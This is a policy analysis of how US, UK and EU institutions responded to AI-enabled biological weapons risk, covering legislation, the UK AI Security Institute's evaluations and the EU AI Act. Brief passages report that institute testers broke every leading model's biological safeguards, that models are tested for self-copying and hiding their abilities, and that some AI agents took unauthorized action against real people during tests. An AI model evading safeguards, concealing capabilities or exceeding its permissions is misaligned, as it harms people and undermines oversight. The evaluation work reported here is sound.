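Congress took up biotechnology as a national security matter about a year before ChatGPT appeared. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2022 created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) to review the field. The commission also had to consider what it would take to "advance and secure" American biotechnology, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025).

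Four of the commission's original 12 members were sitting legislators: Senators Todd Young and Alex Padilla, and Representatives Stephanie Bice and Ro Khanna. The others came mostly from industry, universities, and the defense and intelligence agencies. The commission's advice therefore had ready sponsors in both parties and both chambers, which few expert reports have.

### AI in the commission's reports

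NSCEB's *Interim Report* (December 2023) said the US still led the world in biotechnology. It set out three themes for future work: preparing the government, speeding up innovation, and protecting against misuse. The misuse chapter took up three of the report's 19 pages.

By April 2025 the commission thought the US was falling behind China in key areas. Its final report, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (NSCEB, 2025), makes 49 recommendations to Congress and calls for at least $15 billion over five years. Four of the 105 pages of recommendations cover protection against harm. The July 2026 edition still carries the April 2025 date and has the same number of recommendations.

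The final report treats AI mainly as an accelerator. The commission argues that AI is helping to turn biology from a science of discovery into one of design, and that whichever country masters the combination will gain wealth and military power. It expects a "ChatGPT moment for biotechnology" and fears that the US could never catch up if China got there first. One of its examples is BioMap, which was founded by the chief executive of the Chinese technology firm Baidu and announced a life sciences model with more than 100 billion parameters.

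Most of the commission's AI proposals are about data. The Department of Energy would build a "Web of Biological Data", a single point of access for researchers, and NIST would set standards to make datasets usable for training AI models. The National Science Foundation would create a network of cloud laboratories, automated facilities that scientists control remotely, partly to generate more data.

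The commission does discuss misuse in its report, sometimes in lurid terms. It imagines enemies using engineered microbes to weaken bridges, or new pathogens that nobody can trace. It mentions non-state attackers, but the attackers it describes are usually rival governments. It also predicts that people will soon be able to engineer biology as easily as they now use computers, and presents this as an opportunity. Biosecurity specialists worry about the same prospect, because it would put dangerous work within reach of more people.

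The recommendations are even more lopsided. Sorting all 49 by their main purpose gives the following counts.

| Main purpose | Recommendations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Build up American biotechnology | 34 | Investment fund, simpler regulation, military purchasing, worker training |
| Restrict or monitor rivals, chiefly China | 10 | Bans on certain Chinese suppliers, export controls, limits on investment |
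| Serve competition and protection about equally | 4 | Wargames, international norms, protection of critical infrastructure |
| Prevent misuse and accidents | 1 | A new body for biosafety and biosecurity |

Competition accounts for 44 of the 49 recommendations, or 90%. Some of these classifications are arguable, since two recommendations on export controls and one on intelligence about adversaries also concern hostile military uses of biology. Moving those three and the four mixed recommendations into the last row would raise its total to only eight, or 16%.

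Only one of the commission's 49 recommendations deals with misuse, but it is broad. It would create a body to look for emerging risks, fund safety research, license high-containment laboratories and enforce the screening of DNA orders. The body would deal with accidents as well as attacks. None of the recommendations specifically calls for testing AI models for biological risk, although the new body's work on "advanced tools" might include this.

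The commission's reasons for wanting a new body fit poorly with the legibility explanation. It found that many agencies already responsible for biosecurity and biosafety consider this work peripheral to their main missions and have little incentive to do it. The government took 13 years to update its guidance on screening DNA orders. The commission would put the new body in the Department of Commerce, which it says has a culture of promoting innovation and experience in setting standards. The commission consulted more than 1,800 people, so it would probably have described the biodefense agencies differently if they had been pressing hard for action on AI.

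The count for misuse is low partly because the commission deliberately left most of biodefense to others. It names the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a separate panel now based at the Atlantic Council think tank, as the group that covers the full range of biological threats. The National Academies had also published their study of AI and biosecurity for the Defense Department a month before the commission's final report.

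The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, however, made AI the sixteenth of its technology priorities only in July 2026, in *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), after a public meeting on the subject in June. It now thinks AI "fundamentally transforms" the biological threat, and wants investment in model evaluation and safeguards as well as in detection and treatment. Its members may well have worried about AI earlier, but others put it on Washington's agenda.

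### What became law

The commission's most prominent proposal was a National Biotechnology Coordination Office in the White House. Young and Bice introduced the National Biotechnology Initiative Act (S. 1387 and H.R. 2756) to create one. By August 2026, neither version had received a committee markup, where members amend a bill and vote on it, according to the appendix on legislation in Sherwood-Randall's Belfer Center report. Maddox's *Why a US senator wants a biotech leader in the White House* (2026) reported that Young was still calling for a White House biotechnology leader that September. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. The commission's authority expires on December 31, 2026, according to NSCEB's *Biotechnology Key to Securing Critical Mineral Supply Chains* (2026).

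The commission did much better with the defense authorization act. Congress passes one every year, so members attach proposals that would struggle to get a vote alone. Burlin O'Connell, who heads the biotechnology trade group MassBio, reported in *CEO Innovation Policy Update* (2025) that the final draft for fiscal year 2026 contained 17 provisions the commission had recommended. The provisions included a Biotechnology Management Office in the Pentagon and new authority to fund pilot plants. President Trump signed the act in December 2025.

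Defense legislation also restricts government purchases from named Chinese biotechnology companies, and Sherwood-Randall's report recommends extending those limits to more Chinese sequencing and AI equipment. In October 2026, the Treasury put another of the commission's ideas into effect by including biotechnology in a rule on American investment abroad.

More provisions may follow, since both armed services committees put biotechnology into their defense bills for fiscal year 2027. NSCEB's *Biotech Further Cemented as Top Tech Priority for Defense* (2026) presents the House version as a way to counter China. According to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026), the full House had passed its bill by mid-October, but the Senate's bill had only cleared committee.

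By the commission's own count, 35 of its recommendations had received bipartisan "legislative action" in at least one chamber by May 2026, and members of Congress had introduced 21 standalone bills (NSCEB, 2026). "Legislative action" includes steps well short of passing a law, so the count is a better measure of congressional interest than of success.

### The AI biosecurity bills

Legislators have also written bills that treat AI and biology as a threat. The table compares the main ones with four bills from the commission's agenda. The status of each bill is from Sherwood-Randall's appendix, as of August 2026. Bills from the 2023–24 Congress lapsed when it ended.

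| Bill | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| **Commission's agenda** | | |
| National Biotechnology Initiative Act (S. 1387, H.R. 2756) | Create a White House coordination office and a national strategy | No markup or floor vote |
| Web of Biological Data Act (S. 4770, H.R. 9307) | Have the Energy Department run a portal for AI-ready data | No markup or floor vote |
| AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act (S. 4069, H.R. 7907) | Have NIST standardize biological data for AI models | No markup or floor vote |
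| Cloud LAB Act (S. 2676, H.R. 7801) | Support remote-access laboratories, with identity checks and audits | No markup or floor vote |
| **AI and biological threats** | | |
| AI and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act (H.R. 4704) | Have HHS assess how people might misuse AI for biological attacks | Lapsed without a markup |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (S. 5616) | Let a Commerce office review advanced models and block their release | Lapsed without a markup |
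| AI public health threats strategy bill (S. 501) | Require an HHS strategy for AI-related health threats | No markup or floor vote |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Have the Energy Department evaluate advanced models before deployment | No markup or floor vote |
| Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act (H.R. 1736) | Require yearly Homeland Security assessments, including of CBRN threats | Uncertain, as the appendix may list it under the wrong Congress |
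| **DNA screening** | | |
| Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act (H.R. 3029) | Have NIST develop standards for screening DNA orders | Markup, no floor vote |
| Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) | Make screening compulsory for all suppliers, under Commerce | No markup or floor vote |

Two of these bills proposed changes to the voluntary system of testing AI models. S. 5616 covered CBRN and cyber risks and would have let officials block a model's release. S. 2938 would require developers to provide the information needed for federal evaluations of loss of control, cyber misuse and CBRN risks. Neither bill singles out biological risk.

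Most bills fail in any Congress, so the lack of progress proves little by itself. The commission's standalone bills did no better than the threat bills, but the commission could also get its proposals into the defense act. Its proposals for military purchasing and manufacturing obviously belong in a defense bill, whereas a public health strategy for AI does not.

The appendix contains 29 entries on biosecurity, biodefense and pandemic preparedness from the two Congresses. Seven had received a markup and two had received a floor vote. One of those two, the BIOSECURE Act of the 2023–24 Congress, would have barred federal agencies from buying from biotechnology companies linked to foreign adversaries. The other would have required Senate approval of any World Health Organization pandemic agreement. Neither bill was mainly about the use of AI or any other tool to make a weapon.

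Bills on biological threats appear to have done better at the committee stage. Four of the seven markups were for bills on DNA screening standards, pandemic preparedness or biodefense diplomacy, and only two were for bills aimed at foreign biotechnology companies. Sherwood-Randall calls the list representative rather than complete, so small differences between these counts mean little. Still, committees were willing to work on biological threats.

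### A race or a threat?

The best-known warning to Congress about AI and biological weapons came in July 2023, three months before President Biden's executive order on AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that within two to three years AI could enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks.

More recent hearings have focused more on competition. In April 2025 a House Armed Services subcommittee scheduled a hearing on the commission's final report. The House Science Committee's *Balancing Biotechnology Innovation and Biosecurity* (2026), a subcommittee hearing held that September, was subtitled "Securing U.S. Leadership in a Global Race". The committee filed it under global competitiveness, oversight and research security. The witnesses came from the American Enterprise Institute, the Hoover Institution and Johns Hopkins, and none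 was a serving biodefense official.

On October 22, Representative Sheri Biggs introduced three bills on Chinese dual-use technology (Bergeson, *House Bills Targeting Chinese Technology in U.S. Defense Systems Would Address Biotechnology*, 2026). In November, the House committee on competition with China was collecting industry support for its own biotechnology proposals (Select Committee on the CCP, *Endorsements Roll In for Select Committee’s Biotech Policy Recommendations*, 2026).

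Although Congress has discussed AI biology as a threat, it has legislated on it mainly as a matter of international competition. It has passed limits on Chinese suppliers and created an office to promote military biotechnology, but it has not required anyone to test an AI model for biological risk.

The commission regards competition and security as one agenda, so it would reject this contrast. It argues that the best deterrent to biological weapons is to master biotechnology well enough to prevent, detect and respond to any attack. Better data and more factories would help companies make vaccines and treatments quickly. Safety rules that researchers trust would also prevent the sudden moratoriums that have interrupted risky work in the past. Sherwood-Randall, who is much more worried about misuse, likewise writes that innovation and security are "not competing objectives".

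Some biosecurity specialists evidently agree with the commission. NTI (2025) supported its proposed safety body and wanted that body to be an "innovation hub". The Cloud LAB Act also combines safety and innovation. It would expand remote laboratories while requiring identity checks and records of experiments. The commission's argument is persuasive for vaccines, disease detection and laboratory safety.

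The commission defines "sensitive" biological data as data that could identify a person or group, and its main concern is that China might obtain Americans' genetic information. Sherwood-Randall is also concerned about datasets that could help AI models produce something dangerous, and wants tighter controls on access to them. A collection of pathogen data could fall outside the commission's definition because it identifies nobody. The Web of Biological Data Act provides for cybersecurity, but as Sherwood-Randall summarizes it, the act includes no check on whether a dataset would make a biological model more hazardous.

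Relations with China are another point of conflict. The commission wants to "slow China down", but allows cooperation on biosafety and biosecurity where prudent. Sherwood-Randall recommends a regular dialogue between American and Chinese officials, companies and scientists on AI-enabled biological risks. Competition with China gives the United States reasons to cut scientific ties, but reducing the risk from terrorists or accidents requires China to screen DNA orders too. Legislators can pursue both aims, but will sometimes have to choose between them.

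If Congress treated AI biology mainly as a race with China, the legibility explanation is doubtful in its current form. The armed services committees and the House's China committee took up the subject. They already knew how to write purchasing bans and fund defense manufacturing, and had used similar measures for semiconductors. Existing routines still shaped the response, but they were routines for competing with China, and the size of the biodefense establishment had little effect.

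The threat bills support the explanation somewhat more. Their sponsors used familiar categories such as CBRN and public health preparedness, and proposed giving work to existing departments. But the two bills that would have given HHS, the largest biodefense spender, the lead on AI threats got no markup, while the DNA standards bill, which relies on NIST, got one. These are only a few bills, but the pattern matches the executive branch's practice of giving such work to a standards agency.

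A defender of the explanation could broaden it to cover any existing government routine, including those for trade and defense procurement. The broader version would fit Congress better but be very hard to refute. In the Belfer appendix's separate list of AI governance bills, the only two with a recorded floor vote deal with sexual images made or shared without consent, including deepfakes. One of them, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, became law in 2025. Congress therefore acted on deepfakes, which no security agency had prepared for, before it acted on AI-assisted biological weapons. The defender could reply that criminal law already covered similar abuse, but almost any danger resembles something that some part of government already handles.

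## The United Kingdom: high prominence with a smaller bureaucracy

When ChatGPT appeared, Britain had about a sixth of America's biodefense funding, by the nearest available figures. It has since built an AI testing institute with about eight times CAISI's annual budget, and in October 2026 the head of MI5, the domestic security service, named biological weapons as the misuse of AI that worried him most. This poses a problem for the legibility explanation, which predicts that biology's share of a government's AI effort rises with its biodefense readiness. The size of the problem depends on who in Britain raised the risk first and how much of the institute's effort goes to biology.

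### The Taskforce and the Bletchley summit

The institute grew out of a temporary team. In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large systems behind chatbots, and in June it appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. Ministers modeled the taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines under another investor who answered directly to the prime minister. By September the new team had become the Frontier AI Taskforce. Officials had borrowed a way to hire outsiders quickly from the pandemic, and it would have worked for almost any risk.

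At first the taskforce was meant to help Britain build and adopt AI as well as make it safe. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* traces the institute's safety mission to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalls them telling him that AI was advancing faster than even they had expected, with large consequences for government, jobs and national security. He describes a general warning and does not mention biology.

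The prime minister's office and three companies started the British effort, which fits the legibility explanation badly. Biosecurity officials had probably noticed AI on their own, since the Biological Security Strategy of June 2023 already listed it among the technologies creating new risks, and a government strategy usually takes much longer than a month to write. But this doesn't show that they pressed for a testing program.

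Before the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the government published several papers on what advanced AI could do. One, *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025*, drew on intelligence assessments. It warned that terrorists could use AI to gather knowledge about attacks, including chemical, biological and radiological ones, though they would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. It rated digital risks such as hacking and fraud as the most likely and the most damaging in the short term.

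The summit made biological risk more prominent. In the Bletchley Declaration, the EU and 28 countries, including the US and China, named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern. Britain drafted the text as host, and it brought biological risk to the attention of many governments that had no specialists of their own. The declaration also made British policy part of the reading that the three governments share, and this shared reading makes them hard to treat as separate cases.

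Sunak announced at the summit that the taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute. The institute is now working under its third prime minister. Labour could easily have closed it in 2024, and its survival suggests that support for it did not depend only on a scare in 2023.

### The 2025 renaming

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would leave bias and freedom of speech to others. The US made a similar change four months later, and both bodies kept biological risk in their remit.

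The two governments treated loss of control differently. The description of CAISI's new role no longer mentioned the autonomy of AI systems, while Britain's AI Security Institute kept testing whether models could copy themselves or hide their abilities. In February 2026, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*, the institute announced 60 grants for research on keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions, from a £27 million fund that includes partners' money. The updates list no comparable fund for biology. Under the legibility explanation, work on loss of control should have struggled to get staff and money because no British agency had a routine for it in 2022, but it received both.

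### The chemical and biological team

The New York Times reported in May 2026 that the institute has roughly 100 employees and £360 million in government funding. The annual budget is far smaller, so the £360 million must cover several years. It also covers every risk the institute studies, and the government does not publish the share that goes to biology.

The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, a job advertisement from the summer of 2026, gives the best description of the team. According to the advertisement, the team studies AI's growing abilities in scientific research, its potential for chemical and biological misuse, and how well technical safeguards work. It combines machine learning researchers and software engineers with virologists, bacteriologists, behavioral scientists and people who have long worked on chemical and biological policy. For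 the following year, it planned to expand its testing considerably and work more closely with AI developers, drug companies and the security services.

The successful candidate would test specialized biological models and find out whether good results on a computer carry over to real experiments. The team can use published data, expert reviewers or outside laboratories for the experimental part, so it apparently does not need its own laboratory.

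Pay at the institute runs from £65,000 to £145,000. At the top level, the government nearly doubles the basic salary of £74,605 with a "technical allowance" of £70,395 to attract specialists. AI companies still pay far more. The New York Times found that many of the institute's staff had turned down packages worth millions of dollars, and some called the job a "tour of duty".

Applicants must have worked directly with biological AI models and have a strong background in machine learning. Experience at Dstl (the defense laboratory at Porton Down), the Ministry of Defence or the UK Health Security Agency is only desirable, and the advertisement mentions it alongside experience at universities, biotechnology firms and AI companies. This is one post, and the team already has biosecurity specialists. Still, the criteria suggest that the team is not simply an extension of the biodefense bureaucracy,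 which would probably have required biodefense experience.

The team is unusually well placed in government. The advertisement's promise of "direct lines to No. 10" is credible because the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also served as an AI adviser to Prime Minister Keir Starmer. Its interim director in May, Adam Beaumont, had been a senior AI official at GCHQ. The team therefore had a short route to the prime minister and the intelligence agencies if a test result was worrying. CAISI is much further from the president, although the White House has recently become involved in running it.

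### What the institute found

For its first two years, the AI Security Institute shared its results mainly inside government and with AI companies. In December 2025 it published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary covering more than 30 models released up to that October. In biology and chemistry, the report compares models with people who have PhDs or similar professional experience.

| Test | How it worked | Experts' score | Models by late 2025 |
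|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | More than 280 open-ended questions on experiments, techniques and general knowledge | 38% | Up to 60% better, or about 61% |
| Laboratory troubleshooting | Open-ended questions about common problems in experiments, which AI models graded | 44% in biology | Almost 90% better, or a little over 80% |
| Troubleshooting with images | Three sets of photographs and questions of the kind a novice might send | 42%, 48% and 64% | Ahead of experts for the first time in mid-2025 |
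| Writing protocols | Step-by-step laboratory instructions, with scores below 5 out of 10 counting as unworkable | Not stated | First workable protocols in late 2024 |

The percentages in the last column need some care. "60% better" means a gain of about 23 percentage points over a low starting score. AI models also did much of the grading, and the institute is still working on how to check them. However, the institute had people try selected protocols in a real laboratory, which provides evidence that most written tests can't.

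Models were weaker at putting a whole task together. In 2025, they could search databases for the genetic sequences a design needed, but had trouble assembling them into a complete design. AI agents have improved a great deal since then.

The result that got the most attention came from an uplift study in which people without scientific training tried to write a protocol for a demanding virology task, some with a leading AI model and some with the internet alone. The AI group had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", but odds are successes divided by failures, and a ratio of odds can be quite different from a ratio of probabilities.

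The institute did not give the success rates alongside the ratio. The figures below are invented to show what 4.7 times the odds would mean at different starting success rates.

| Internet group that succeeds | AI group that succeeds | Times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.5 |
| 10% | 34% | 3.4 |
| 30% | 67% | 2.2 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

"Almost five times as likely" is right only if hardly anyone in the internet group succeeded. If more of them did, the effect is still large, and even the bottom of the confidence interval would be a serious result. But the figure measures knowledge-based uplift, meaning help with a written plan.

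On bench work, the institute reports that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have access to an AI model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. These findings may still be consistent with the large trial by Hong and colleagues, where AI made no significant difference to whether novices completed the core tasks. People who consult a chatbot often may simply be more diligent, and the institute gives no success rate for a group without AI, so its claim adds little to the trial's evidence.

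The institute's testers also got past the safeguards on every leading model they tested. An expert needed about 10 minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. Safeguards against other kinds of misuse were often much weaker. So the companies had put some of their best defenses into biology, presumably for their own reasons as well as the government's. The institute cautions that getting a model to answer does not show that the answer is accurate or that a novice could use it.

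In its announcement, the UK government (2025) described all of these as "controlled tests, not real-world use". The institute also warns against treating the results as a forecast, and thinks it may generally underestimate what models can do. It withholds the details of its most sensitive tests, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from checking them. In a review of the year, the institute argued that such findings show why the UK government needs this capacity in-house. The institute has an interest in saying so, but the argument is fair, because CAISI has stopped publishing its assessments and few other public bodies could have produced these findings.

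### Biological models in 2026

The institute has since moved on to the specialized models that its new recruits will study. On October 26, 2026, it published two pieces of research on them. One is about open-weight protein models, which anyone can download and modify. Developers can try to make these models safer by removing hazardous material from the training data. The institute found that this reduced the unwanted abilities without doing much damage to the others. The protection might not last if someone trained the model further.

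An earlier result for chatbots was more encouraging. The University of Oxford (2025) described a study of text models that it conducted with the institute and the research group EleutherAI. Stephen Casper, a co-author from the institute, said that a model trained on filtered data "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. The newer work suggests that a government cannot assume filtering will work for every kind of open model and has to test biological models separately.

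The other October study tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. Some developers keep their tools private and control who may use them. If an agent can reconstruct such a tool from the scientific paper, those controls protect much less than they seem to, and a government would have to consider what researchers publish as well as which tools they release.

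Both studies support Britain's claim to take biology seriously, but they are a small part of the institute's recent public output. Of the 41 posts it listed from February to late October 2026, only these two are mainly about biology, while at least eight are about models' skill in cyberattack or cyber defense. Several more are about AI agents that misbehaved, including some that took unauthorized action against real people and organizations during one of the institute's tests.

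The number of posts is a poor measure of the institute's effort on biology, because it has good reason to publish less about biology than about anything else. It could have a large biological program that mostly produces secret briefings. But the public record doesn't show biology dominating the institute's work, and it is much easier to establish that biological risk is prominent in Britain than that it is more prominent than other risks.

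### MI5 and the AI Threat Assessment Centre

Sir Ken McCallum, MI5's director general, gave his annual speech on threats to the country on October 13, 2026. Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) reports that his greatest fear about AI in the wrong hands was a terrorist group making biological weapons, possibly with pathogens that do not yet exist. He said this had not happened yet, but MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack.

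McCallum was particularly concerned about people with few skills. According to CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026), he said that "comparatively low sophistication actors" might become more capable if governments failed to put effective guardrails around AI. Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity specialist at King's College London, told the Guardian that states and well-resourced groups were the more immediate worry, since AI "amplifies expertise that is already there". Constantin (2026) presents both views in *MI5 opens an AI threat centre*. If McCallum is right, a security service has to watch many people who would once have been harmless, but if Lentzos is right, it can concentrate on a much smaller number it probably knows about already.

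In the same speech, McCallum announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre, based at MI5. Its purpose is to "separate the bluster from the realities", according to *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (Khanna, 2026). It is the service's third center of this kind, after those for terrorism and for threats from hostile states. Like the terrorism center, it will assess evidence from many sources. The terrorism center also sets the national threat level, according to ProtectUK, the official counterterrorism advice service.

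When AI became a serious concern, MI5 used its existing practice of bringing people from several agencies together to agree on an assessment. ProtectUK lists the spread of weapons of mass destruction among the main threats to national security, so AI-assisted bioweapons clearly fell within MI5's work.

The routine is for assessing threats in general, though, and has little to do with biodefense. Constantin names the National Cyber Security Centre, the National Crime Agency and the AI Security Institute as the bodies that supply the center with experts, but not Porton Down or the Health Security Agency. Those two may well contribute in other ways, and the institute can bring its own biologists. But if biodefense agencies had been behind the center, at least one of them would probably be among its named partners.

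The timing also does not fit the legibility explanation. MI5 announced its center almost three years after Bletchley, when biological risk was already prominent, so the formal structure inside the security service followed the government's interest instead of creating it. The delay does not mean that intelligence officials had ignored the subject, because they were involved in the meantime through the institute's advisory board and its recruitment.

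McCallum has also worried about dangers outside MI5's traditional work on spies and terrorists. In October 2025 he said that MI5 was looking at potential threats from AI that escapes human control, and that it would be "reckless to ignore" AI's potential to cause harm, according to iNFOnews.ca's *MI5 chief says China is a daily threat to UK security*. In 2026 he added that people have no experience of facing anything smarter than themselves.

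### Prominence without binding rules

This attention has not produced any legal duty, and testing AI models remains voluntary. According to The New York Times, the institute's researchers do not receive information about how companies train their leading models. They can find out what a model does, but they have to guess at much of why it does it.

Screening of synthetic DNA orders is also voluntary in Britain. In October 2024 the government published guidance asking suppliers to check both their customers and the sequences they order, and asking buyers to choose suppliers that do so. A British supplier that skips the checks breaks no screening law, and a laboratory that buys from it loses no public funding as a result. The new American policy will at least put federal grants at risk. Britain scores 1 on the scale for binding force for both DNA screening and AI model testing.

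Four years after ChatGPT appeared, Britain still relied on guidance for DNA screening, the area where having suitable regulatory categories should have helped most. An order for DNA fits existing categories far better than a chatbot conversation does, because it is for a physical product with a seller, a buyer and an address, and Britain already had rules on pathogens and genetic modification. The government has also resisted compulsory AI testing, so a general reluctance to regulate companies may explain the reliance on guidance better than a shortage of suitable categories or staff.

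### Does the British case refute the legibility explanation?

Britain had far less biodefense than the US, but it founded the larger institute, hired a dedicated biological team and kept both through two changes of prime minister. If a large bureaucracy led governments to take up the risk, we would expect the US to have acted first and done more.

But Britain's biodefense was small mainly in absolute terms. Relative to population or economic output, it was much closer to the American level, so the two countries may have been too similar in readiness for a difference in prominence to prove much. The prediction is also about biology's share of each government's AI effort. The larger institute could be spending a larger, smaller or equal share of its money on biology, and neither government publishes that figure.

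Defenders of the explanation can even cite Britain as support. They might argue that a compact state absorbs a new danger faster than a sprawling one because the people who understand biological weapons can reach the people who decide more quickly. American biodefense was scattered across many departments, whereas the institute's leaders could talk directly to the prime minister and GCHQ, and most of the relevant defense scientists worked at Porton Down.

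This argument has some merit, but it assumes the British system was more unified than it was. The centralized arrangements for biological security date from June 2023, after the government had already announced its AI taskforce. Constantin reports that McCallum said his new center would give the government "a single version of the truth", because departments might otherwise offer competing views. The government would not have needed the center if it already had a unified view of AI threats.

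The argument also changes the explanation's original prediction that more readiness would bring more prominence. If a small establishment can count as readier because it is compact, then high prominence in Britain and in the US both confirm the explanation, and low prominence in either would too. The revised explanation is useful only if its proponents choose a measure of centralization in advance and then use it to predict prominence in governments nobody has studied yet.

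A more basic difficulty is that Britain's centralized government may well explain why it moved before others did, but explains much less well why biological weapons were on its list from the beginning. Easy access to Downing Street helps work on any risk the prime minister cares about. It helped cyber testing in April 2026, when the institute published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model within six days of the company's announcement, and it seems to have helped research on loss of control too.

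The Taskforce's internal papers from the summer of 2023 could show where the idea of biological tests came from. Hogarth's recruits may have brought it with them, since some came from AI companies and universities where people had been discussing biological risk for years. If the papers show instead that scientists at Porton Down or biosecurity officials in the Cabinet Office asked for the tests before Downing Street did, that would be the best British evidence for the legibility explanation.

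## The European Union: treaty limits and biological risk as a product risk

Britain has a team of biologists and close ties to its intelligence agencies, but no binding rule on AI models. The European Union is in nearly the opposite position, with a law that requires the developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce biological risk. Biological weapons are a serious threat to national security, which the EU's treaties leave to the member states, so the EU regulates biological risk as a risk of the products that companies sell.

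### What the treaties leave to member states

The EU can act only where its treaties give it the power. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows a member state to withhold information if it thinks disclosure would harm its essential security interests. A French defense laboratory could therefore test a chatbot's knowledge of pathogens and keep the results from the European Commission.

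The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the same treaty, which lets the EU replace differing national laws with common rules so that goods and services can move freely across its internal market. The legal argument for covering biological weapons has five steps:

1. Member states are responsible for national security, so the EU cannot run or regulate their defense and intelligence work.
2. The EU can set common rules for products where differing national rules would obstruct trade.
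3. Those rules can aim at safety, including protection from crime and terrorism.
4. An AI model on sale across Europe is such a product.
5. The EU can therefore make the developer check whether the model would help someone build a weapon, provided that governments' own security uses stay outside the rule.

The third step is the most open to challenge, but the EU's Court of Justice has accepted it for guns. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, the EU tightened its firearms directive. The Czech Republic objected that the real purpose was to fight crime and terrorism, and that the EU's power to regulate the market did not cover this. The court dismissed the case in 2019. The EU also used Article 114 for its 2019 regulation on explosives precursors, which restricts sales of ordinary chemicals that people can turn into bombs. Like those chemicals, a chatbot has a harmless use for most buyers.

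The EU's power to regulate its internal market has limits. In 2000 the European Court of Justice struck down a directive that banned most tobacco advertising, because much of the ban did nothing to help trade or fair competition. An EU rule on secret research in a state laboratory would probably fail for a similar reason. A safety rule for commercial AI models is much easier to defend, since 27 different national rules would make the models harder to sell across the EU.

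### National security and public security

The national security exclusion in Article 2(3) of the AI Act exempts AI systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The word "exclusively" keeps the exemption fairly narrow. Under the Act's explanation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 24*, a system with both a military and a civilian purpose stays within the Act, and a military system comes under it if someone later uses it for civilian purposes or police work. The Act does not cover an army's use of an ordinary commercial model for secret work, but the developer still has its usual duties for the version it sells to everyone else.

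The recital classes "public security" as civilian. The term covers protecting people and institutions from crime and other dangers, and the EU regularly legislates on it. National security is narrower. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court of Justice described it as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, including against terrorism that could seriously destabilize a country.

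A biological attack could threaten both. The subject of a rule therefore can't settle who has the power to make it, so the court has looked at whom the rule regulates. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned French laws that made telecom companies keep customer data for the intelligence services. Several governments argued that EU privacy law did not apply. The court disagreed, holding that a national security purpose does not by itself put a measure beyond EU law. EU rules covered the duty on private companies, but not surveillance that the state carried out itself without involving them.

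Later cases have also kept the exclusion from growing. In a 2022 judgment on a case arising from an Irish murder conviction, the court refused to let governments treat even serious crime as equivalent to a threat to national security. The court has also been strict about Article 346. Austria had one company print its passports without inviting competing bids, citing the need for secrecy, but in 2018 the court found that Austria had not shown why a competitive process could not protect its secrets.

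None of these cases was about AI, and the AI Act's exclusion has its own wording. A government could reasonably claim that a contractor testing models for its intelligence service falls outside the Act. But a developer's duty to test its own commercial product looks much more like the duty on telecom companies than direct state surveillance.

The treaties therefore restrict the EU's access to information and its power to act more than they restrict which risks it can name. The EU can name biological weapons as a risk in law and fine a company that ignores that risk, but it cannot order a national defense laboratory to help with a test or demand an intelligence assessment of which groups are looking for pathogens. It depends on the FAR.AI consortium for some of the weapons expertise it lacks.

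### How biological weapons entered the AI Act

The Commission's April 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on such rules in December 2023. In the final law, several provisions together create the duty to deal with biological risk.

| Provision | What it does | How it covers biological risk |
|---|---|---|
| Recital 110 | Gives examples of systemic risk | Mentions CBRN risks, including lower barriers to developing weapons |
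| Article 3(65) | Defines systemic risk as a large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models | Includes harm to public health, safety and public security |
| Article 51 | Presumes that a model has those capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations | Has no separate threshold for biological models |
| Article 55 | Makes providers test such models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the models | Applies to any biological risk that meets the definition |
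| Code of practice | Offers one way to comply with Article 55 | Has signatories assess CBRN risk for every such model |

A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duties, and the articles on general-purpose models do not mention biological weapons. A company that rejected the code could in theory argue that its model posed no systemic biological risk. It would have trouble persuading the Commission, since the recital mentions this risk and the definition of systemic risk covers public health and public security.

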